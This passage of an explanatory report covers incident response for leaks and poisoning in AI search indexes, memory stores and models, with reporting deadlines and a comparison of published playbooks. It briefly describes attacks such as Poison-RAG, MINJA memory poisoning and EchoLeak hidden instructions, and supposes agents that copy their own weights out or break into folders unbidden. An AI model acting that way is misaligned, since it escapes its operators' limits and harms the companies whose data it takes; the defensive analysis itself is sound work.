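| Passages and answers for all 30 days | 5, or 60 if the assistant shows its sources |
| Passages only, for all 30 days | 60 |
| Passages and answers for the last 14 days | 600 |
| None | 600 |

If the company had logs for only the last 14 days, it couldn't rule out that someone had retrieved any given chunk during the missing 16. The logs would point to the right 60 people, because the questions on days 23 and 30 retrieved all four chunks between them, but the company couldn't know that those were the right people.

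Meghnagi and colleagues suggest asking what a compromised session could reach, as well as what the attacker did. In the payroll case, counting everyone whose data was reachable gives 600 people, or more if the folder contained other misfiled documents. That is a sensible figure for the first hour, when nobody has read the logs, but if it were used as the final figure, 595 people would get an alarming letter about salaries that nobody saw.

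For some leaks, the largest count is correct even if the assistant's logs are perfect. If an outsider copied the whole index, all 600 people are affected, regardless of what employees asked the assistant. The same is true if the outsider took only the embeddings, because stolen embeddings count as stolen text. If someone copied the retailer's fine-tuned model, the equivalent count is everyone in the support tickets used to train it.

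### Keeping evidence of data that has to go

Responders want to delete the payroll entries quickly, but those entries are also evidence. Once they are gone, nobody can match a logged chunk key to its text or check whether chunk 12 listed 15 people or 50. The team can usually keep the evidence by copying the entries and restricting access to the copy before deleting the originals.

The delay does little harm because the filter has already stopped the leak. But if a database is open to the public, the team should block access before copying anything. Once the route is closed, the team pauses any automatic deletion of logs. A company that keeps logs for 30 days has a complete record on day 30 of the payroll leak, but it loses the first day's logs that night and another day's every night after.

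The team then copies the affected entries, the folder's permissions as they stood, the relevant conversations and memory records, and the versions of the model and instructions. It should note who made the copy and when, and compute a hash so it can later show that nobody has altered the copy. The team should keep the copy in storage that only a few named people can access and that neither the assistant nor the indexers can read. Nobody should delete the live entries until this is done.

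How much of the index the team needs to copy depends on the logs. If the logs list the retrieved chunks, copying the 40 payroll entries is enough. If they contain only prompts, the team needs a snapshot of the whole index to repeat the searches, because the other entries affect which chunks a search returns. A full snapshot is riskier to keep, so the team should delete it after identifying the chunks that were retrieved.

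The evidence copy still contains everyone's pay, so somebody should set a date for deleting it. European privacy law requires the company to document the facts of a breach, its effects and the company's response, so that the regulator can check. A list of chunk keys, questions and counts may be enough for that, without keeping the 600 salaries. But the company should ask its lawyers before deleting anything, because a court can require it to keep far more than the team would choose.

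### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, often because users had asked it to.

At a hearing in January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it hadn't said whether it would save those conversations without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright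 Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

OpenAI says the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans or customers on the zero-data-retention service. OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach. Meanwhile, it kept the conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

This would have affected anyone trying to clean up a leak at the time. Suppose an HR officer in Chicago had pasted salaries into a personal ChatGPT Plus account in June 2025 and deleted the chat an hour later. The officer's employer could normally have expected OpenAI to erase the chat within 30 days. Under the order, OpenAI had to keep it indefinitely, and the employer could do nothing to change that.

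The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to, ended OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted conversations on 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so a deleted chat from Chicago may still exist. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites, that the publishers had identified.

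In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered to search the logs and produce only the relevant conversations. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another set, of 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

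*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes the publishers' allegations that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and, for two years, concealed tools that could search them. OpenAI didn't immediately comment.

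Few companies will face an order this broad. But in the US, a company's duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit can begin before any order, once it should expect to be sued. A team that deletes payroll entries after an angry employee has mentioned a lawyer could turn a modest privacy problem into a worse legal one. A separate, restricted store like OpenAI's is a reasonable way to keep such data without leaving it in use.

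### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

A leak can fall under several reporting rules, each with its own trigger and starting point.

| Rule | Who must report | Reportable leak | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | When the organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible |
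| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most capable models | A serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Weight theft or access that results in death or injury | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
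| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Not before 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect | 72 hours |

The payroll company and the retailer mainly face the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a breach. Britain kept that limit when it left the EU. Article 33, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires the notice to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, and to give the approximate number of people and records affected where possible. A company that misses the deadline must explain why.

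Under GDPR, a company has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, even if it is still investigating. According to Legiscope's *GDPR Article 33*, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Suppose an employee complains at 10 a.m. on Monday that the assistant "seems to know people's bonuses", and the team finds the assistant's answer in the log at 4 p.m. on Tuesday. The deadline would then be 4 p.m. on Friday. If her complaint had included a screenshot of the answer, the company would probably have been reasonably certain on Monday morning.

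The team may not have a final count by Friday, but Article 33 allows a company to report in phases. The company could first report that the leak may affect up to 600 people, then correct this to five once someone has read the answers. If it rents the assistant from a supplier that handles the data on its behalf, the supplier has to tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company then reports it to the regulator.

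Logs also affect whether the company has to report. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains that notification is the rule, and that a company that doesn't notify must be able to show there was no risk. If complete logs show that the only data in any answer was the Leeds manager's job title, the company has a good argument for not reporting. Without logs, it can't make that argument, even if the leak was the same. Under Article 34, the company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

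The 72-hour deadline still applies, but the EU may relax it. The European Commission has proposed allowing 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU member states backed 96 hours in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports. They also want companies to report through a national entry point instead of a single European one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament agrees its own position.

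Other European rules may apply to particular industries. Meghnagi and colleagues mention NIS2, for incidents that disrupt essential services, and DORA, for financial firms.

### Stolen weights and the narrow AI laws

The rules on stolen weights cover very few companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its security chapter applies only to models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways. But the Commission has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026.

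The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines exfiltration of weights as an unauthorised person or the model itself accessing them or transferring them from secure storage. An intruder's opening the weight file would therefore count, even if they didn't copy it. Using a model through a vendor's account, as a group reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview, probably wouldn't count, because the weights could have stayed in secure storage.

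BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and a two-day deadline for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. After the first report, developers send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the remaining systemic risk. A developer could therefore close the case while copies of its model are still circulating.

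California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Lawmakers added that condition in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

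If somebody copied a frontier model today and put it on a torrent site, the developer would not have to report the theft under the weight-theft clause unless somebody was hurt as a result. On a plain reading, the 15 days to report would begin when the developer discovered the injury and its link to the theft, perhaps months after it discovered the theft itself. The clause is therefore a poor way to warn the authorities while they could still help.

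New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Registration for large frontier developers is already open, but no reporting deadline applies until the new year. Neither state's AI law would require the retailer to report its stolen chatbot model, so its main duty is still to report that the thief may be able to extract customers' personal data.

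## How response plans for these assets have been written

Several organisations have published response plans for AI systems since 2025, and most of these plans handle poisoning better than leaks. A published playbook covers the whole response to a fake policy in a search index, but a team whose index is exposing a payroll file has to assemble its own playbook from parts of several documents.

The Coalition for Secure AI published the most detailed plan in October 2025, with sample playbooks for six kinds of attack. Two months later, a NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), went through NIST's Cybersecurity Framework line by line and noted what changes for AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), described AI-IRS, a design meant to contain a fault without shutting down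 the whole system. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft cover less, mostly in product documentation on switching memory off and deleting it.

| Plan | Asset | Leak or poisoning | Containment | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Search index | Samples cover poisoning | Quarantine the data source, check what searches return | Remove bad data, rebuild embeddings | Copy of the vector database |
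| Coalition for Secure AI | Memory store | Samples cover poisoning | Reset memory, separate sessions, purge conversation history | Delete or relabel records | Memory snapshot, trace logs |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Model | Lists both, but the sample covers poisoned training data | Switch to a safe version, slow down requests, revoke leaked keys | Retrain from a trusted version | Copy of the weights |
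| Megas and colleagues | AI systems in general | Both | Same methods as for other systems | Backups, rollback or retraining | Model settings, dataset versions |
| AI Safety Institute | Indexes, agents and models | Discusses both, but its scenarios involve bad data or planted instructions | Switch off the smallest affected part | Switch to a clean backup or another model | Records of searches, sources and memory updates |
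| NIST, NSA and CISA | Agents, including any that copy weights | Either, if the agent acted without instructions | Block or terminate the agent | Strengthen containment before restarting | Collect, keep and analyse it |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's product pages | Memory stores | Either | Microsoft's switch stops Copilot using saved memories | Delete original messages and extracted memories separately | Left to the customer |

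Only the Coalition gives separate containment steps for each kind of system, but some of those steps could hurt an investigation into a leak. For an assistant with memory, it suggests purging the conversation history, which may be the only record of who saw the leaked information.

It also recommends making forensic copies before containment. That order does little harm with a poisoned index if the copy is quick. But the filter should come first with the payroll file, or the assistant will keep quoting salaries while somebody copies the index.

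The Coalition's logging list is much better suited to leaks. It includes the requester's identity, the prompt, the answer, the retrieved documents and an identifier that connects them. It leaves out the index version and changes to memory.

### The Poison-RAG playbook, step by step

Poison-RAG is a research attack on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The attacker changes an item's descriptive tags so that a search ranks the item higher or lower. According to the Coalition, hiding a popular item this way is easier than promoting an obscure one.

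The playbook for this attack has seven steps:

1. Software watches for new tags that don't fit the item.
2. If it finds none, the playbook ends. If it finds a suspicious tag, the team continues.
3. The team temporarily removes the item from the vector index.
4. It alerts the people who look after the tags.
5. They check the tags by hand and remove, revise or approve them.
6. The team regenerates the embeddings and refreshes the index for the approved items.
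7. It logs the incident and marks it for long-term monitoring.

This procedure is sensible for bad tags because the team takes the item out of use before anyone investigates, a person makes the decision, and searches use the corrected tags after the rebuild.

Suppose, though, the company with the misfiled payroll file has only this playbook. The file's tags are accurate, so the software in step 1 raises no alarm and the procedure ends at step 2. If an employee complains and somebody starts at step 3 instead, the result is better at first, because removing the payroll entries stops searches from returning them.

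The reviewers look at the tags, find "payroll", "2026" and "confidential", and approve them all. The team follows every instruction, but the leak starts again when it puts the payroll entries back in the index in step 6.

A careful reviewer would probably notice the salaries and stop. But the playbook gives them no reason to ask who can read the file, and it has no steps for correcting the folder, clearing saved answers or finding out who has already seen the salaries.

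### The memory playbook

The Coalition also wrote a playbook for MINJA, the attack that plants false reasoning in a shared memory. Software looks for new memories that drift from their usual meaning, duplicate others or contain the linking notes the attack relies on. When it finds one, the team suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the session from users. The team also sends analysts a snapshot of the memory, the logs and the suspected chain of questions. The analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones to confirm the attack.

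The team then deletes or relabels the bad records, retrains or resets the agent if the attack has affected its planning, and finally logs the incident.

Relabelling happens to suit a leak in which a true memory, such as the one about the grievance, is labelled with the wrong user's name. But the detector would probably miss it, because the memory appears only once and has no suspicious wording.

The playbook also has gaps when memory is poisoned. In the medical version of MINJA, the agent shows clinicians the wrong patient's data, but the playbook doesn't require the team to find out which clinicians saw whose records, or to trace the summaries and other memories that the agent made from the planted memory.

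A similar playbook, for an attack called AgentPoison, comes a little closer to covering leaks. Its software monitors for odd records and for unusual patterns in what the agent retrieves. Monitoring retrieval might catch an employee whose questions suddenly return payroll chunks, if someone has configured the software to treat those chunks as unusual.

### The missing leakage playbook

In its summary, the Coalition names "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook that a company might have. The sample library doesn't include that playbook, and none of the six it does include covers a leaking index, memory store or model.

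The closest playbook covers ordinary cloud storage. It follows the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, where an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall to get temporary credentials and used them to copy the personal data of more than 106 million people. In the playbook, the team isolates the affected server and disables the stolen credentials. It then narrows the permissions, uses the access logs to work out what data was taken and when, and notifies regulators and customers.

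Only one of the Coalition's six samples has steps for establishing what information got out and for telling the people affected. Those two steps are much of what an AI leak playbook needs. Replacing "storage logs" with "retrieval logs" would adapt the first to the payroll case, and the second would need almost no change.

A team following the sample prompt-injection playbook could easily miss a data leak. If the team received an EchoLeak email, software would detect the hidden instruction in retrieved content, and the team would then re-rank or remove that content, alert the security centre and log the event. These steps help prevent a repeat, but the playbook doesn't include checking whether Copilot has already sent company data to the attacker.

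The sample playbook for poisoned training data stops even earlier. Software scans the data, a person reviews the scores and confirms whether poisoning is likely, and the playbook ends there in either case. It covers only detection, as its label indicates, so a team that finds poisoning needs another playbook for the response.

### Steps that the format doesn't include

The samples use CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format developed by the standards body OASIS. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that both people and software can read. The format is designed to let organisations exchange playbooks and run them with different security tools, so that software can carry out the routine steps and people can do the rest.

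According to the Coalition, version 2.0 has eight kinds of step: start, end, action, parallel, if, while, switch and playbook-action. A parallel step runs several branches at once, a while step repeats until a condition changes, and a playbook-action starts another playbook.

Five of the six samples use a step called "decision", which is not on that list. The same five give their type as "incident-response", which is not one of the eight types the Coalition permits, such as detection, mitigation and remediation. Only the training-data sample uses the listed steps and states which version of the format it follows.

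A person can easily read the other five, but software that accepts only the listed steps would probably reject them, and a team might discover this during an incident. The fix is simple because most of the decisions are yes-or-no questions, which an if step can handle, and the one with three possible answers could become a switch. A company that wants to automate any of these playbooks should first convert it and run it in a test system.

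### What NIST's draft leaves to standard practice

Megas and colleagues divide their advice into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The first matters most for a leak. Under Respond and Recover, their draft covers 21 desired outcomes, such as "Incidents are contained". For 14 of them, they begin their advice on securing AI systems by saying that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

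Reusing existing methods is reasonable for escalating an incident, telling interested parties or completing the paperwork. The claim that the methods "remain the same" is much less convincing for containment. A team that took it literally could disconnect one replica of a payroll index and leave the others answering queries.

The draft is also inconsistent about containment. In the neighbouring column, on AI used for defence, it recommends AI-specific measures, such as quickly removing a compromised agent's privileges. The advice on eradication is split in the same way. The draft treats standard practice as enough for securing an AI system, but says a company that uses AI for defence should look for poisoned training data and vulnerable AI software. Training data can also be poisoned in systems that aren't used for defence, such as a support chatbot.

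The response plans are more helpful on recovery. Under these plans, a company may only need to restore a backup, update software or change credentials in simple cases. In harder cases it may have to return to an older version, and in the hardest it may have to retrain the model completely. The plans relate the choice to the type of attack, the type of model and the severity of the incident. They leave out whether the data is wrong or has only been exposed, which largely determines whether a backup will help.

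Two other entries would help in a leak. One notes that leaked personal data may trigger a legal duty to notify. The other recommends that companies record when they trained a model and on which version of a dataset. The retailer with the leaking chatbot could use that record to find the last model trained before a given support ticket arrived.

All of this may change, because the document is a preliminary draft that NIST published to collect comments. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the comments as under review and showed no newer draft.

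The page also has a new name for the project. US agencies now often write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write AI. NIST uses "Generative SI" for models that produce text and images, so the new term covers ordinary chatbots as well as more capable systems.

### Containing the smallest part

The AI Safety Institute describes a case very close to the payroll leak, in which an assistant searches a dataset that accidentally contains personal information and the operators can't isolate the files containing it. They may then have to shut down the whole system. The Institute proposes building systems so that operators can switch off one data source, connection or memory function at a time.

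The Institute judges a company's readiness by observability (how well people can see what the system did) and controllability (how precisely they can intervene). A payroll company with good retrieval logs but no filter could see the leak but do little about it. If it had a filter but no logs, it could stop the leak, but it might have to block the whole HR folder because it couldn't tell which file was responsible. The Institute expects this kind of overreaction when operators have control but can't see the cause.

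AI-IRS would keep a record of every component, what depends on it and which containment measures are available. In the payroll case, the person on duty could look up the index and find that it has three replicas, that two applications depend on it and that a tested filter exists for each folder. That record would be useful even if the company adopted nothing else from the design.

In the more ambitious part, "AI as an Incident Judge", an AI would infer the cause of a fault, choose the smallest effective containment measure and send the order to the affected system. It would also use the results to respond faster next time.

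Such a judge would be less useful for a leak than for a malfunction, because abnormal behavior triggers it. An assistant that finds a payroll file and accurately answers a question about bonuses is working normally. The judge would need evidence that the employee had no right to the answer, but a mistaken folder permission would indicate that the employee did. The judge might also need access to the leaked passages, which would make it another system to protect. The Coalition likewise warns that attackers may target AI tools used in an investigation.

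A company could still safely let software apply a filter as soon as someone makes a credible report, because a filter is easy to reverse. A person should approve any deletion of records, since it is hard to reverse and can destroy evidence.

The Institute calls AI-IRS a conceptual framework and expects detailed implementation guides to follow. It illustrates the framework's benefits with three invented scenarios. In the first, an agent ships goods after reading a hidden instruction. In the second, mislabelled training data leads to bad business decisions. In the third, an attacker changes a company's help pages, and its call-centre assistant tells everyone that returns are free. The company can fix this by switching to a backup of the pages. None of the scenarios is a leak, so although AI-IRS describes the payroll problem better than the other plans do, it gives no example of solving it.

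### Agents that act without instructions

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address "SI control incidents" rather than leaks. The agencies define such an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so breaks the limits its operator set. A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them.

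By this definition, an agent under test that copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to would be a control incident. So would an agent that broke into the payroll folder on its own initiative while working on an unrelated task. The payroll leak doesn't count because the assistant did what the employee asked, and EchoLeak doesn't count because the instructions came from an attacker.

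The agencies chose this focus because they wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the practices particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Existing guidance covers outsiders who attack a computer system. It offers much less help when the system itself causes the problem, and the agencies treat this second case as the new one.

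These plans assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Developers should use temporary infrastructure where possible, restrict communication between agents, and allow network access only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should test these controls with people and other AI systems before relying on them.

Some of the practices would help an ordinary company with a leak:

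- Write down the intended response to particular scenarios, and build the means to enforce it automatically.
- Set up a channel through which outsiders can report a problem.
- Record near-misses as well as incidents.
- Verify containment, and strengthen it, before restarting.

In the payroll case, a near-miss would be a file that sat in the index for a week without anyone retrieving it. Nobody's pay would have leaked, but the folder permissions would need the same correction. The last practice fills a gap in the Coalition's samples, which have no condition for putting a system back into use.

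In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance neglects the people and companies an agent harms, whom the subtitle describes as "dangerously exposed". The objection is partly fair. The guidance includes one practice on coordinating with affected parties and another on receiving their reports, but both are instructions to the organisation that runs the agent. It contains no procedure for a company whose files somebody else's agent has copied, and that company may depend on the developer to tell it what the agent took.

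### A playbook for a leaking index

The table below shows the Poison-RAG playbook rewritten for the payroll leak. It is an illustration that nobody has tested in an incident. The names, times and thresholds would differ between companies.

| Part | Poison-RAG playbook | Version for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software flags a suspicious tag | Anyone reports an answer that the requester had no right to see, or a log shows one |
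| Owner | The team that looks after tags | The incident lead on duty, with the folder's owner and an index engineer named in advance |
| First action | Remove the item from the index | Within 15 minutes, filter the file out of every application that searches the index; if nobody knows which file it is, block the folder |
| Evidence | Flagged tags and their scores | Pause the indexers and the deletion of logs; copy the entries, folder permissions and relevant conversations to restricted storage |
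| Deletion | Remove or correct the tags, rebuild the index | Correct the folder first, then delete the entries, any copies under other names and the saved answers; list the snapshots and when they expire |
| Test | None | From a restricted account without the filter, request the entries by key and ask direct and reworded questions on every replica; repeat after the indexers have run |
| Condition for reopening | None | Both rounds of tests find nothing, and the folder's owner confirms who can read it |

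The trigger for a response changes most. The team has to check whether the person who received a record should have seen it, so an employee's complaint is a better trigger than a content scanner.

A plan should name who takes the first action, because that action can't wait for a meeting. The Coalition suggests making an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, having an engineer do it, and consulting legal staff. This is sensible for a shutdown that affects the whole company, but for a filter on one HR folder, the company should get the lawyers' agreement in advance and let the person on duty act alone.

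The team can reopen search before it closes the incident. If it deletes the payroll entries on 1 June and both rounds of tests pass the next morning, it can lift the filter on 2 June. The company keeps 14 nightly snapshots, so the last one containing the payroll file disappears after the backup on the night of 14 June. The incident should stay open until that snapshot is gone and somebody has decided whom to notify. The restricted evidence copy needs its own deletion date.

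In CACAO terms, the first action is an ordinary action step. Copying the evidence and alerting the privacy team can run in parallel. The test fits a while step, which sends the team back to deletion as long as a search still returns payroll data. An if step then checks for the folder owner's approval before the filter is removed.

The same outline works for the other assets, but the steps differ. For a memory leak, responders first suspend recall and saving for the users involved. The deletion step may mean correcting a user label, and the test has to include questions from another user's account. For a model that repeats support tickets, responders usually start by switching to the version from before the fine-tuning, and deletion means retraining.

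The outline works badly for stolen weights because the company can close the route the thief used and replace exposed keys, but it can't test or reopen the thief's copy. A plan for stolen weights should therefore put notification much earlier, and its condition for closing the incident can only cover the company's own systems.

### Separate playbooks or additions to old ones?

A company could write a full playbook for each AI asset, or add AI steps to the playbooks it already has. The Coalition favours specific playbooks, including one for unauthorised retrieval. Megas and colleagues recommend that teams categorise AI-related reports separately, which gives some support to this approach.

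The main advantage of a separate playbook is speed. The person on duty at night needs a page that begins with "filter the file", and may not find it in a general data-breach procedure that starts with servers and passwords. A separate playbook is also easier to give to the engineers who run the index, since they may have no interest in the other forty pages of the general procedure.

But somebody has to recognise the incident as an AI problem before they open the AI playbook. The AI Safety Institute points out that teams often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and find the connection to AI only during the analysis. The payroll leak might reach the company as a complaint to HR that a manager has been gossiping about bonuses. Whoever handles that complaint will probably open the privacy playbook or no playbook at all.

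Separate playbooks also duplicate work. Three assets that can each leak or be poisoned would need six playbooks, all with similar steps for evidence, notification and communication. If the EU extends its reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours, a company would have to update all six. Small companies are unlikely to keep up. The Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese firms had made any emergency arrangements for security incidents.

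Most of the general frameworks are designed to build on existing work. The Institute presents AI-IRS as a layer over NIST's general guidance, although it attributes four stages to Revision 3 that come from the 2012 guide, which Nelson and colleagues replaced. Megas and colleagues say their profile isn't meant to replace existing frameworks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists plans to update NIST's general incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources for model developers.

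For most companies, adding to the existing data-breach playbook is the better choice for leaks. Near the top, the playbook should have the responder check whether an AI system can search or remember the exposed data, or has trained on it. If so, the responder turns to a one-page supplement for that asset, which lists the first action, the people to call and the test to run. This keeps the steps for notifying people in one place. Companies whose playbook covers only deliberate attacks, as CISA's does, also need to widen it.

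Separate playbooks make more sense where the old ones have no close equivalent. An agent that acts without instructions is one example, and a planted memory that spreads between linked agents may be another. The two approaches can also be combined, because CACAO allows one playbook to start another. An AI playbook could filter the payroll file and then call the company's existing notification playbook.

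### Little evidence from drills

This preference rests on reasoning, because the published plans offer little evidence of how well either arrangement works. The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter and practical drills in which teams analyse logs, test containment and measure their response times. It also suggests practising the response to an attempt to copy a model, but it doesn't report results from any of these exercises. Most of its case studies summarise research on attacks, which is good evidence that the attacks can work but not evidence of whether the playbooks stop them.

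NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills that cover detection, recovery and reporting as well as the immediate response. The AI Safety Institute's before-and-after scenarios are fictional, so its claims of faster recovery are predictions.

The Capital One breach suggests that a well-written plan doesn't prove readiness. The bank had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and kept logs, according to the Coalition's account, but it learned of the theft from an outsider.

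A company could test its response plan with a small exercise. It could put a fake payroll file with invented employees in a folder that the indexers read, save a copy under another name, and let the assistant answer one question from the file. An employee would then report the answer to the help desk without mentioning AI. The company could measure how long the team takes to apply a filter, and check whether it finds the renamed copy and the saved answer and correctly counts the invented employees whose pay appeared.

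Running the exercise with two teams, one using a separate AI playbook and the other using a supplement to the data-breach playbook, would give a rough comparison. Starting with the help-desk report is important because a separate playbook is most likely to fail at recognising that an incident involves AI, and organisers who announce an AI incident have already done that step for the teams.
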